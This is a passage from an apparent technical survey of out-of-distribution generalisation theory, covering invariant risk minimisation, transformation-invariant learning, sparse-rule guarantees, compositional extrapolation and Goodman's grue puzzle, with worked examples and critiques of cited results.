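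If the training hospitals come only from cities, rural hospitals have zero probability in the population the learner samples from. A predictor can then do well in all the training hospitals, however many there are, and still fail in every rural one. The same failure occurs with test inputs that never appear in training.

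## Shifts that leave a known relationship unchanged

A guarantee can cover domains that the training data never sampled, such as the rural hospitals above, if the learner uses a correct assumption about what those domains have in common with the training data. One such assumption is that test inputs are training inputs passed through a map that keeps their labels, such as a rotation of an image. Another is that some relationship between inputs and labels holds in every domain, and the learner identifies it by comparing training domains.

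### Training inputs passed through a map

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, give the learner a collection M of maps. Each map T changes every training input x to T(x) and leaves its label y alone. Let err_T(h) be the probability that h(T(x)) differs from y. The learner must return a predictor h with

max over T in M of err_T(h) ≤ min over f in H of [max over T in M of err_T(f)] + ε.

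The learner applies every map to every training example and returns the predictor whose largest error over the maps is smallest. Let v be the VC dimension of the class of functions that apply a map from M to the input and then a predictor from H. A sample of order (v + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough.

The proof is short because h errs on a transformed input exactly when the composed predictor, which applies the map and then h, errs on the original input. The original inputs come from the training distribution, so i.i.d. theory applies. With a sample of this size, the training error of every composed predictor is close to its true error, so the largest training error over the maps is also close to the largest true error.

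If the collection M of maps is finite, v is at most of order d + ln|M|, where d is the VC dimension of H. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of maps, because the learner can generate data for every test distribution from a single sample. In the previous section, it grew in proportion to the number of domains an adversary could choose.

Rotating, translating or masking an image is a linear operation on its pixels. If H is a class of neural networks whose first layer can be any linear map, a linear transformation followed by such a network is another network in H, so v is no larger than d even when the collection of transformations is infinite. Montasser and colleagues also apply this result to convolutional networks, but a convolutional layer cannot represent every linear map, so the proof does not cover them in general.

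In other cases v is far larger than d. Suppose there are 300 possible training inputs, of which only 200 occur, all with label 1. For every set of 100 inputs, M contains a map that sends all 300 inputs to new points that no other map uses, and H contains a predictor that outputs 0 only at the new points that came from those 100 inputs. H has VC dimension 1, and the predictor for the 100 inputs that never occur makes no errors under any map. But after 100 examples, a learner that must return a member of H can only guess which unseen inputs never occur. Under some map, it errs on at least a quarter of inputs on average. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a learner that may return any predictor would need fewer examples.

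If some predictor in H is perfect under every map, it is enough to train as usual on all the transformed copies of the data, a common practice called data augmentation. If no predictor is perfect, augmentation minimises the average error over the maps instead of the largest. To reduce the largest error, Montasser and colleagues retrain repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the maps on which earlier predictors did badly. This takes 8 ln|M|/ε² rounds, or about 14,700 for 100 maps and ε = 0.05.

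### Choosing the collection of maps

A designer who does not know which maps matter may include too many. Suppose one predictor errs on 1 per cent of inputs under two maps and on 49 per cent under a third, while another errs on 49 per cent under all three. Both have a largest error of 49 per cent, so the min-max rule may return either. Montasser and colleagues propose returning the predictor with low training error under the most maps. If some predictor in H has error at most ε/3 under k maps, the learner's predictor has error at most 3ε under at least k maps. The learner can tell from its training data which maps these are, but not whether the test data will come from one of them.

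The guarantee applies only if the correct rule gives x and T(x) the same label. Even a rotation can violate this condition, since half a turn changes a 6 into a 9. Montasser and colleagues cite Brenier's theorem that, under mild conditions, some map turns any given distribution of training inputs into any given distribution of test inputs. A rich enough collection can therefore match the inputs in any such covariate shift, but the labels carried over with them may be wrong. In the threshold example from the first section, adding 0.5 turns the training inputs into the test inputs and gives them all label 0. The true threshold is 0.7, so 60 per cent of these labels are wrong.

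If M contains every map, the impossibility results apply again. For any predictor that outputs both labels, some map sends each training input to a point where the predictor is wrong, so its largest error is 1. If half of the labels are 1, the best predictors in H are the constant ones, whose error is 50 per cent, the same as random guessing. The choice of M must therefore reflect knowledge about the task.

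### Relationships that hold in every training domain

Designers often cannot list the possible changes but have data from several domains, which this literature calls environments. In *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen use such data to find the causes of a label. They assume that how the label depends on its direct causes is the same in every domain, while anything else may change. For example, suppose the label is lung disease, which smoking causes and which causes coughing. A hospital that hands out cough medicine changes how often people with the disease cough, but not how often smokers develop the disease.

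Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the measured variables. It keeps a subset if the label depends on those variables in the same way in all training domains. With high probability it keeps the set of true causes, so a variable that belongs to every kept subset is very likely a cause.

Single pixels are not causes in this sense, so the method does not work directly on images. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore let the learner construct its own features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation φ and a classifier w that minimise the total loss over the training domains, subject to one constraint:

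in every training domain, no other classifier applied to φ has lower loss than w.

For squared and logistic loss, this means that the average label of images with a given representation is the same in every domain where that representation occurs.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated the method with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, but a random 25 per cent of labels are wrong. The colour agrees with the label more often in some domains than in others.

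| Predictor | Accuracy in first training domain | Accuracy in second training domain | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produces a predictor that relies on colour, which predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time in the pooled data, and its accuracy falls to 10 per cent at test. The IRM constraint rules this predictor out. If red goes with label 1, then 90 per cent of red images have label 1 in one domain and 80 per cent in the other, so no single prediction for red images is optimal in both. A predictor that combines colour with shape violates the constraint for the same reason, so the best remaining predictor uses shape alone.

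The learner's only evidence against using colour is the difference between the two training domains. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85 per cent of the time in both, it would have met the constraint and had a lower training loss than shape.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, ask when a relationship that is stable in training stays stable elsewhere. Suppose a numerical parameter determines the domain, as the reliability of colour does here. If the distribution is an analytic function of the parameter, its behaviour on any short interval determines it everywhere. For almost any two training domains, a relationship that is stable across both is then stable across all domains. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, because the distribution may change in one way over the training range and in another way outside it.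 The result assumes finitely many possible inputs and exact knowledge of the training distributions.

### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a linear model in which each input is a linear mixture of stable features, whose relationship to the label is fixed, and k changing features, whose averages for each label vary between domains. All features have Gaussian noise, and the learner has unlimited data from each domain. Apart from degenerate cases, the solution of the invariant risk minimization (IRM) problem uses only the stable features if and only if there are more than k training domains.

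With too few training domains, some combination of changing features looks stable. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and two changing features each have noise of variance 1. Given y, the features have means 2y and 0 in one training domain, and 0 and y in the other. The first feature plus twice the second then has mean 2y and the same variance in both domains, so it meets the IRM constraint and lowers the training loss. In a new domain where the means are −2y and 0, this combination usually predicts the wrong label. A third training domain would usually show that the combination is not stable.

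The coloured digits have one changing feature, so two domains suffice. With 1,000 changing features, the learner would need 1,001 domains, but the image collections in the previous section have four each. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few domains, a predictor that uses only changing features can meet the constraint and have lower training error than the best stable predictor.

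### Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

When features are mixed nonlinearly, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and fails elsewhere. For each training domain, they draw a ball in the space of changing features that contains nearly all of that domain's examples. The predictor uses only stable features inside these balls and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor outside them.

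Suppose there are 1,000 changing features and each ball's radius is 22 per cent larger than the typical distance of an example from its domain's average. Then fewer than one training input in 10 trillion falls outside the balls. The practical version of IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty, and this predictor's penalty is close to zero. But almost all inputs from a domain moderately far from every training domain fall outside the balls. If the changing features are also reversed strongly enough in that domain, the predictor errs on at least about 97.5 per cent of its inputs.

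Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works only if the training domains roughly cover the possible test domains, in which case ordinary training should do about as well. Their theorem shows that a bad predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the theorem also assumes the domains barely overlap.

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure in domains that do overlap. The penalty in the practical version, IRMv1, only checks whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would lower the loss in some domain. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time in both training domains, while colour does so 80 per cent of the time in one and 75 per cent in the other. With labels of +1 and −1, a predictor that outputs ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they conflict passes this check, although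 it uses colour. The quantity checked changes linearly with the reliability of colour, so if it is zero in two domains, it is zero in all of them, and adding training domains would not rule out this predictor.

When colour is right only 10 per cent of the time, this predictor has a squared loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the best predictor that uses shape alone. All three output the same labels, so they have the same error rate and differ only in their confidence.

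Small samples can also make the constraint too strict. If shape predicts the label correctly 75.5, 74.5 and 74.9 per cent of the time in three training domains, instead of exactly 75, and the colour frequencies are also slightly off, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfies the constraint exactly. A milder penalty avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its strength. Arjovsky and colleagues chose theirs partly by test performance. When Kamath and colleagues tried random settings on the original coloured digits, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training, but the network with the best training objective had a higher test loss than always outputting 0.

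### How much variation can grow in unseen domains

Real features are rarely perfectly stable. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes a limit on how much a feature's variation can grow from the training domains to the set of all domains. A feature's variation over a set of domains is the largest distance between its distributions in any two of those domains, given the same label. Its informativeness measures how far apart its distributions for different labels are, in the domain where they are closest.

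An expansion function s is an increasing function with s(x) ≥ x that approaches 0 as x does. A problem is learnable in this sense if there are an expansion function s and a threshold such that every feature with informativeness above the threshold satisfies

variation over all domains ≤ s(variation over training domains).

In the coloured digits, the probability of a red image given the label differs by 0.1 between the training domains and by up to 0.8 once the test domain is included, so s(x) = 8x. If colour always matched the label in training and was reversed at test, the variation in colour would be 0 across the training domains and 1 across all domains, which no expansion function allows because s(0) = 0.

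Ye and colleagues bound the gap between a predictor's largest error over all domains and its largest error over the training domains. If the predictor's last layer is linear, the gap is at most a constant times s(V), where V is the largest training variation of any normalised linear combination of its features. For the colour predictor, the largest error is 0.2 over the training domains and 0.9 over all domains, so the gap is 0.7, and s(V) is 0.8. For the shape predictor, the variation and the gap are both zero.

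For other predictors, the bound is of order s(V)^(α²/(α + d)²), where d is now the number of features and α describes how quickly the tails of their distributions fall off. If α equals d, the exponent is 1/4, so s(V) = 0.01 gives 0.32 before multiplying by the constant. As a lower bound, for a broad range of expansion functions, there is a problem in which the best predictor with training variation V has a gap of at least a constant times s(V). The lower and upper bounds use different measures of distance between distributions, so they do not match exactly.

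The main weakness is that the expansion function depends on unseen domains. Assuming that one exists means assuming that informative features that are stable in training stay stable elsewhere. Ye and colleagues tested this assumption on about 2 million features from networks trained on Office-Home, a collection of images in four styles. No expansion function fitted all the features, because some uninformative ones were stable in training but varied a lot elsewhere. One did fit the features with informativeness above 0.15, but Ye and colleagues needed the held-out domains to find it.

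The theory also suggests choosing between trained networks by validation accuracy minus a multiple of their variation. Compared with choosing by validation accuracy alone, this raised average accuracy on unseen domains by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on three image collections.

### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both the inputs and the label. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the example of predicting which households receive food stamps, where a state's economic policies may affect both income and eligibility. When the confounder's distribution changes between domains, the inputs, the labels and the relationship between them can all change at once. Only the joint distribution of inputs and labels given the confounder, which the learner does not observe, stays the same.

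Suppose, for example, that the label is Y = X − 2U, where the confounder U is 0 in one domain and 4 in another, and the input X varies around an average of U. Within each domain, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But X and Y both average 0 in the first domain, while in the second X averages 4 and Y averages −4, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards if X varies little within each domain. A predictor that is also given the domain's average X can subtract twice that average from X to get the right answer in both domains and in new ones.

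In a similar experiment by Reddy and colleagues, linear regression on X learned the wrong direction, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs corrected the direction. This resembles the leukaemia example in the previous section, where a patient's unlabelled cells indicated which rule applied.

Their main theorem uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much A reveals about B. Let D be the domain and Ŷ the prediction that a predictor computes from the representation φ. If a hidden confounder affects both inputs and label, and either the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs, the theorem states that

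I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | D) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The last term is information about the label that the predictor extracts but does not use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a learner should maximise the information φ contains about the label within each domain, instead of keeping only relationships that all domains share.

The equation is false in general. Suppose the label equals an input bit in one domain and its opposite in another, equally common domain. The bit is 1 in 49 per cent of cases in the first domain and 51 per cent in the second. Within each domain the bit determines the label, so I(φ; Y | D) is almost 1 bit. But a predictor that sees only the bit learns nothing about the label, so I(Y; Ŷ) is 0. The last term is also 0. The conclusion does hold if φ also reveals the domain, which is why the summary statistics helped. In that case φ carries at least as much information about the label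 as it would within a known domain.

The experiments compared five methods on benchmark tables of real data, such as hospital readmissions and unemployment. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the neural network both minimise ordinary training error. Group DRO minimises the largest loss over the training domains, and VREx penalises differences in loss between domains.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains, all features | Accuracy in new domains, causal features only | Accuracy in new domains, all features |
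|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 69.9% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.1% |

Every method did better in new domains when it used all features than when it used only the causal ones, and ordinary training beat the invariance methods. A non-causal feature can help by carrying information about the confounder. For instance, a household's other characteristics may partly reveal local economic conditions.

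The figures are weaker evidence about the reason. They average five random settings of each method, which disadvantages methods that depend on a well-chosen penalty. IRM was already 14 points behind XGBoost in the training domains, so its poor result in new domains is not mainly due to the shift. Reddy and colleagues also estimate that the relationship between inputs and labels differs greatly between domains, by about 2 bits on most of the data sets. These estimates cannot be right, because a label with two values carries at most 1 bit.

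### The case for invariance

Defenders of invariance can reply that these benchmarks lack the shifts it is designed for. XGBoost lost about 8 percentage points in new domains, whereas ordinary training on the coloured digits lost 75. Discarding unstable features lowers accuracy for little benefit if their relationship to the label usually holds, but if that relationship may reverse, it can be reasonable to accept lower average accuracy to avoid the worst case.

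Defenders of invariant risk minimisation can also argue that many of the failures come from IRMv1 and not from the idea behind it. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes instead to constrain the predictor's average output given the label to be the same in every domain. On one version of the coloured digits, this method had a test loss of 0.29 with the better of two training procedures, compared with 0.47 for the best IRMv1 result, 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an oracle. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method called ZIN, which relaxes the data requirements by using auxiliary information to divide the training data into domains when nobody has labelled them. Both methods still need domains that differ in the right ways.

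Hidden confounding is also consistent with the principle, because the relationship between inputs and labels given the confounder does not change. But the learner needs a measurement that stands in for the confounder.

Stable features can help a learner use unstable ones. Suppose the learner sees unlabelled test images of the coloured digits and knows that shape is right 75 per cent of the time. If colour is right with probability c, and its errors are independent of those of shape given the label, shape and colour agree with probability 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c). They agree on 30 per cent of the test images, so c is 0.1. The learner can then predict the opposite of what colour suggests and be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for shape alone. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier method based on this kind of independence, but ordinary training remained competitive with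 it on a medical data set not constructed for the purpose.

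## Changes in features that the correct rule does not use

The invariance methods in the previous section compare several training domains to identify which features to ignore. A learner with data from a single domain cannot do this, but it can prefer rules that use few features. Aaronson and colleagues prove that such a rule stays accurate when the features it does not use change, provided the correct rule does not use them either.

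In their example, a learner trains on photographs of cats and dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every one. The rule "output 1 for cats" fits these data perfectly. So does a rule that outputs 1 for cats when the pixel is red and for dogs when it is yellow. The second rule is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, one for the animal (1 for a cat) and one for the pixel (1 for yellow), because it outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1. If the pixel is yellow in every test photograph, the two rules disagree on every one, and more training photographs with a red pixel would not help the learner choose between the rules.

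Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed a similar puzzle in 1946. In their version, an object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every observation of a green emerald so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". Aaronson and colleagues model the puzzle with two features, the time and a bit that distinguishes emeralds from sapphires. The ordinary rule predicts colour from the bit alone, whereas the grue rule also uses the time.

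### A guarantee for sparse rules

Suppose each input has n features. A rule is k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of them. Let f be the correct rule, let h be the rule the learner returns, and assume that both are k-sparse. Let A be the set of features that at least one of them uses, and let d be the largest VC dimension of the rules available for any fixed choice of k features. For some constant C, it is enough to have

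m ≥ C·((d + k ln n)/ε)·ln(1/(δε)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits the m training examples has error at most ε on every test distribution in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features, and their relationship to those in A, may change arbitrarily.

The i.i.d. argument requires the test error to equal the error on the training distribution, which can fail under shift. The two are equal here because whether h errs on an input depends only on the features in A, whose joint distribution is the same in training and at test. The i.i.d. theorem therefore bounds the test error. If the joint distribution of the features in A changes somewhat, the weight ratio theorem applies to those features alone.

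Searching for the right features costs little data. Aaronson and colleagues show that the class of all k-sparse rules has VC dimension at most

4d + 10k ln n.

For d = 5, k = 3 and a million features, the bound is 20 + 414 = 434. For 1,000 features it is 227, so multiplying the number of features by 1,000 less than doubles the bound.

The logarithm comes from a counting argument. There are at most n^k ways to choose the features, and each choice gives a class of VC dimension at most d. If the union of these classes shatters D points, it produces all 2^D labellings of them, so some class must produce at least 2^D/n^k. But a class of VC dimension d can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^D labellings once D is much larger than 2d. D can therefore exceed 2d only by an amount that depends on ln(n^k) = k ln n.

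With a million binary features, a learner that considers every Boolean function of any three of them has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ candidate rules. By the bound for finite classes in the first section, 997 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But an exhaustive search for a rule that fits them may have to try about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three features. Aaronson and colleagues leave explicit algorithms as an open problem.

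### Why the learned rule's features must match too

A learner can fail even when the features of the correct rule keep their distribution. In the pixel example, the correct rule uses only the animal, and cats may be equally common in training and at test. The XOR rule is 2-sparse and fits the training data, but it is wrong on every test photograph. The theorem gives no guarantee for this rule, because A then includes the pixel. A learner restricted to k = 1 avoids the error, because the pixel alone does not predict the label in training.

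A learner can fail even when k is small. Suppose half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and in training all the cats are indoors and all the dogs outdoors. "Output 1 for indoor photographs" is a 1-sparse rule that fits the training data perfectly. If half of the cats and half of the dogs are indoors at test, this rule is wrong half the time. The shares of cats and of indoor photographs have not changed, so comparing each feature separately would not reveal the shift. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the joint distribution to match.

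A user with unlabelled test inputs can check the features that h uses but not the features that f uses, because those are unknown. The shift class also depends on which rule the learner returns. One could cover every rule it might return by requiring in advance that every set of 2k features has the same joint distribution in training and at test, but this would exclude every test set in which the pixel changes colour.

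Even so, the theorem depends only on f and h, so if the learner returns the correct rule, the theorem is not vacuous in the pixel example, where the discrepancy bound is.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

Sparsity depends on how the data are encoded. If someone rotates the coordinates, a rule that used one feature may use all of them. The first layer of a neural network often mixes features in a similar way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also consider rules of the form

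f(x) = g(Wx),

where W is a matrix with k rows and n columns, and g is a function of k numbers. Such a rule, a "subspace junta", depends only on the position of x along k directions. The same proof works if A is the subspace spanned by the rows of W for both f and h, and the projections of the training and test inputs onto A have the same distribution.

Finding the directions can take many more examples than finding features. There are infinitely many choices of W, so the counting argument does not apply, and the VC dimension can be infinite even if g is a single fixed function. For example, let g output 1 if the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 otherwise, and let the rules be g(w·x) for all vectors w of length 1 in the plane. To label the points (2, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0) as 1, 0 and 1, we can use a w whose first coordinate is 0.625, or 0.101 in binary. The products are 1.25, 2.5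 and 5, whose whole-number parts are odd, even and odd. Using the desired labels as the binary digits of the first coordinate produces any labelling of any number of such points.

If g is a fixed Boolean combination of t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, the VC dimension is finite and at most

2(kn + t·C(k + ℓ, ℓ))·log₂(12t(ℓ + 1)),

where C(k + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from k + ℓ. For one quadratic inequality in three directions and a million input dimensions, this is about 31 million. Growth in proportion to n is unavoidable, because linear classifiers depend on one direction and already have VC dimension n + 1. A learner that does not trust the given features may thus need millions of examples where a learner that trusts them needs thousands.

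### When no sparse rule is perfect

The agnostic version compares h with the sparse rule f* that achieves the joint error λ, and A contains the features that h or f* uses. If the weight ratio of those features is at least r, and opt is the smallest training error of any k-sparse rule, then a learner that minimises training error on a large enough sample has

err_P(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε.

When the features in A have the same distribution in training and test, r is 1. The proof of the discrepancy bound then works without the discrepancy term, because h and f* disagree equally often on training and test inputs. With opt = 0.02 and λ = 0.05, the test error is at most 0.07 + ε if r is 1, and at most 0.14 + ε if r is 0.5. As before, the learner generally cannot estimate λ.

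### Predicting incomes in Texas from Californian data

Aaronson and colleagues also used US census data from 2024 to test whether sparse predictors transfer better. They trained logistic regression on 81,451 people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, of which 287 came from the features usually used for this task. A penalty on the size of the coefficients set many of them to zero, and weakening it let the predictor use more columns. The accuracies below weight the two income groups equally and are averaged over five random splits of the Californian data.

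| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns and then fell by more than 9 percentage points, while accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed. Californian data alone would therefore not have revealed the drop. Beyond about 100 columns, the predictor also began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states.

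Aaronson and colleagues describe this only as an association. They compared the columns one at a time, but the theorem concerns joint distributions. Nobody knows which features the correct rule uses. The number of columns cannot explain the whole decline, because it rose only from 701 to 702 between the second-weakest penalty and the weakest, while accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0 to 77.3 per cent. A weaker penalty also allows larger coefficients, which may matter as much as the number of columns.

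### New combinations of familiar features

The sparse guarantee fails if the features that the correct rule uses start to occur in new combinations. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study shifts in which the distribution of each feature stays roughly the same but the joint distribution may change much more. They assume that the label is a number and that the correct function is additive:

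f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n).

Dong and Ma study models that add up terms, where each term can be any function of its own feature or group of features. They prove that these models can extrapolate if the covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned, which means roughly that no feature is close to a linear combination of the others. They call their assumptions "stylized".

Suppose recovery time is the sum of an effect of the drug and an effect of age. Young patients recover in 10 days on drug A and 7 days on drug B, and old patients recover in 15 days on drug A. Drug B is 3 days faster, so old patients on drug B should recover in 15 − 3 = 12 days, although none appear in the training data.

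The covariance condition is needed because errors in different terms can cancel out in training. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the learned function is too high by x₁ − x₂. If the features have a correlation of 0.9 in training, the mean squared error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, but it rises to 2 if they are independent at test. As the training correlation approaches 1, the training error approaches 0 and the learner can no longer detect the mistake.

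Some further restriction on the distribution is necessary. If x₁ is symmetric around 0 and x₂ always equals x₁² in training, their correlation is 0, but a predictor that differs from the correct rule by x₁² − x₂ still matches it on all the training data.

When each feature has finitely many values, we can work out exactly which combinations have values of an additive function that the training data determine. Each combination is written as a list of 0s and 1s that marks which value each feature takes. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training data determine the function's value at a new combination if its list is a weighted sum of the lists for observed combinations, with weights that add up to 1. In the drug example, the weights are +1, +1 and −1.

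With two features, this can be pictured as a graph, an idea that goes back to Dong and Ma. Each value of each feature is a point, and two points are joined if their combination occurs in training. If the graph is connected, the data determine every combination.

If the graph is not connected, some combinations remain unknown. Suppose the training data contain only young patients on drug A and old patients on drug B. Adding 5 days to the effect of youth and subtracting 5 days from the effect of drug A still fits both observed averages, but it changes the predictions for both missing combinations. The yellow pixel is a more extreme case. Yellow never occurs in training, so additivity does not determine its effect.

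Even when the graph is connected, a prediction can be too imprecise to be useful, because sampling errors accumulate along the path. If each observed average has a standard error of 1 day, the prediction for old patients on drug B has a standard error of √3, or about 1.7 days. With ten values per feature, a prediction may have to combine 19 observed averages, which raises the standard error to 4.4 days.

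With many features, a small share of the combinations can determine the rest. For m features with d values each, Mahajan and colleagues prove that on the order of md + d ln d combinations, chosen at random, are enough to determine all d^m with high probability. For example, six features with ten values each have a million combinations. At least 55 are needed to determine the rest, and about 1,860 chosen at random are enough with probability at least 90 per cent, if their values are known exactly.

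Mahajan and colleagues apply the same idea to classification. In their main example, the training images show landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability density is the sum of a term for the bird, a term for the background and a constant that does not depend on the image. The densities of the three observed groups then determine the density of the missing one.

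They illustrate the benefit with four groups of points in the plane, centred at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the last group missing from training. The best classifier for the training data never predicts the missing group. If the noise in each coordinate has variance 1/2, this classifier gets the sign of the centre's first coordinate wrong for about half of the missing group's points. A classifier that includes the missing group and treats all four groups as equally likely gets the sign wrong for about 8 per cent of those points. The method requires knowing or assuming how common each group is at test time.

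### When features interact

Additive functions cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. XOR, for example, is 0 when both bits are 0 and 1 when exactly one is 1. An additive function that fits these three cases gives 2 when both bits are 1, but the correct value is 0.

*Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) allows one kind of interaction. It represents each value of each feature by a list of hidden numbers, and assumes that the average label for a pair of values is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in their lists. With one number per value, average recovery time is an age factor times a drug factor. The prediction for old patients on drug B is then 15 × 7/10 = 10.5 days instead of 12. Both models fit the three observed averages perfectly, so those averages provide no evidence about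 which prediction is right.

Simchowitz and colleagues treat the problem as filling in a table whose rows and columns are the values of the two features. They divide the table into four blocks and assume training covers three. A learner can fill in the fourth only if every hidden pattern that matters there also appears in the diagonally opposite block. For instance, if the three observed recovery times had all been 0, the multiplicative model could not determine the fourth. Earlier results for such tables required the number of patterns to be small or their importance to drop sharply after the first few. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a two-stage method also works when the patterns' importance declines gradually, as it tends to in real data.

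*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) allows interactions and makes monotonicity assumptions instead. In its model, noise enters before a nonlinear function acts on the inputs, so the spread of the labels contains information about the function that their average does not.

### Goodman's objection to sparsity

The natural answer to the grue puzzle is that "green" is simpler than "grue", and the sparse guarantee makes this precise by counting features. Goodman had already objected that simplicity depends on the language. He imagined people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green afterwards. They would define "green" as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards, so for them "green" is the more complicated word.

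The same objection applies to the photographs. Suppose the data include the pixel's colour and the XOR of animal and colour as features, but not the animal itself. The XOR rule now uses one feature, and the correct rule uses two. A learner that prefers sparse rules returns the wrong one and errs on every test photograph with a yellow pixel. This does not contradict the theorem, because the correct rule is not k-sparse for k = 1, and A includes the changed pixel for k = 2. But the guarantee depends on having a list of features in which the correct rule is simple.

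Aaronson and colleagues accept that some features must be privileged. They reply that experience always comes divided into distinguished features, such as sights and sounds, and that using subspaces removes the dependence on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The first claim is plausible for a census table, whose columns people chose for their meaning, but it is an assumption about the world that training data cannot confirm.

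The second part is limited, because making the class independent of the coordinates also makes it less able to exclude grue-like rules. The XOR of two bits is 1 exactly when their sum is 1, so it depends on a single direction if g may test whether a number lies in an interval. Such a g makes the XOR rule as simple as the correct one, even in the original features. Restricting g to a single threshold excludes the XOR rule in the original features, but in the altered features it excludes the correct rule instead.

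The learner must also prefer sparse rules. The penalty provided this preference in the census experiment, but the theorem does not show that a neural network trained in the usual way has it. In a photograph, the given features are pixels. Recognising a cat takes thousands of them, and their joint distribution is unlikely to stay the same in new photographs. The guarantee therefore covers the cats and dogs only if an earlier step has turned the pixels into a feature for the animal, and that step must also work on the test photographs.

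## Training on part of the input space and testing on the rest

The additive models of the previous section can handle new combinations of familiar values, but some test inputs have values that never occur in training. For example, a model trained to add five-digit numbers may have to add ten-digit ones. The weight ratio is then 0, and the new lengths are not drawn at random from a population that training sampled, so a guarantee can come only from the structure of H. If just one rule in H fits the training data, a learner that returns it is right on every input, however far from the training region.

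Arguments of this kind involve three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The training data identify the rule, meaning that no other rule in H fits them.
- Some learner finds the rule.
- Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its training error, finds the rule on a particular network.

Data can identify a rule that gradient descent never finds, and a learner can find a rule that the data do not identify.

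### Four learning goals

In Yang and colleagues' setting from the first section, the labelled region grows level by level and eventually includes any given input. For strings, level N might contain all strings of up to N symbols. From some level onwards, the learner must return a rule that is correct on every input. The four learning goals differ in what that level may depend on.

| The level may depend on | H meets the goal exactly when |
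|---|---|
| The rule and the order of the inputs | H is countable |
| The order only | H is finite |
| The rule only | There are finitely many inputs |
| Neither | There are finitely many inputs |

The last two rows assume that H contains more than two rules. If H contains exactly two, those goals are achievable when the two rules agree on only finitely many inputs.

A class is countable if its rules can be arranged in a list. Computer programs are countable because each one is a finite string, and so are neural networks whose parameters have finitely many digits. A learner can therefore achieve the weakest goal for almost any class that a computer can use.

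A learner can meet this goal by going through the list and returning the first rule that fits all the labels so far. If the correct rule is number 40, each of the 39 rules before it is wrong on some input. Once the region contains those inputs, the learner returns rule 40 and never changes its answer. No learner can do this for an uncountable class, because there are only countably many finite sets of labelled inputs and each leads to a single answer.

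If one level must work for every rule, any two rules in H must differ somewhere in the region at that level. A region of s inputs has only 2^s possible labellings, so H must be finite.

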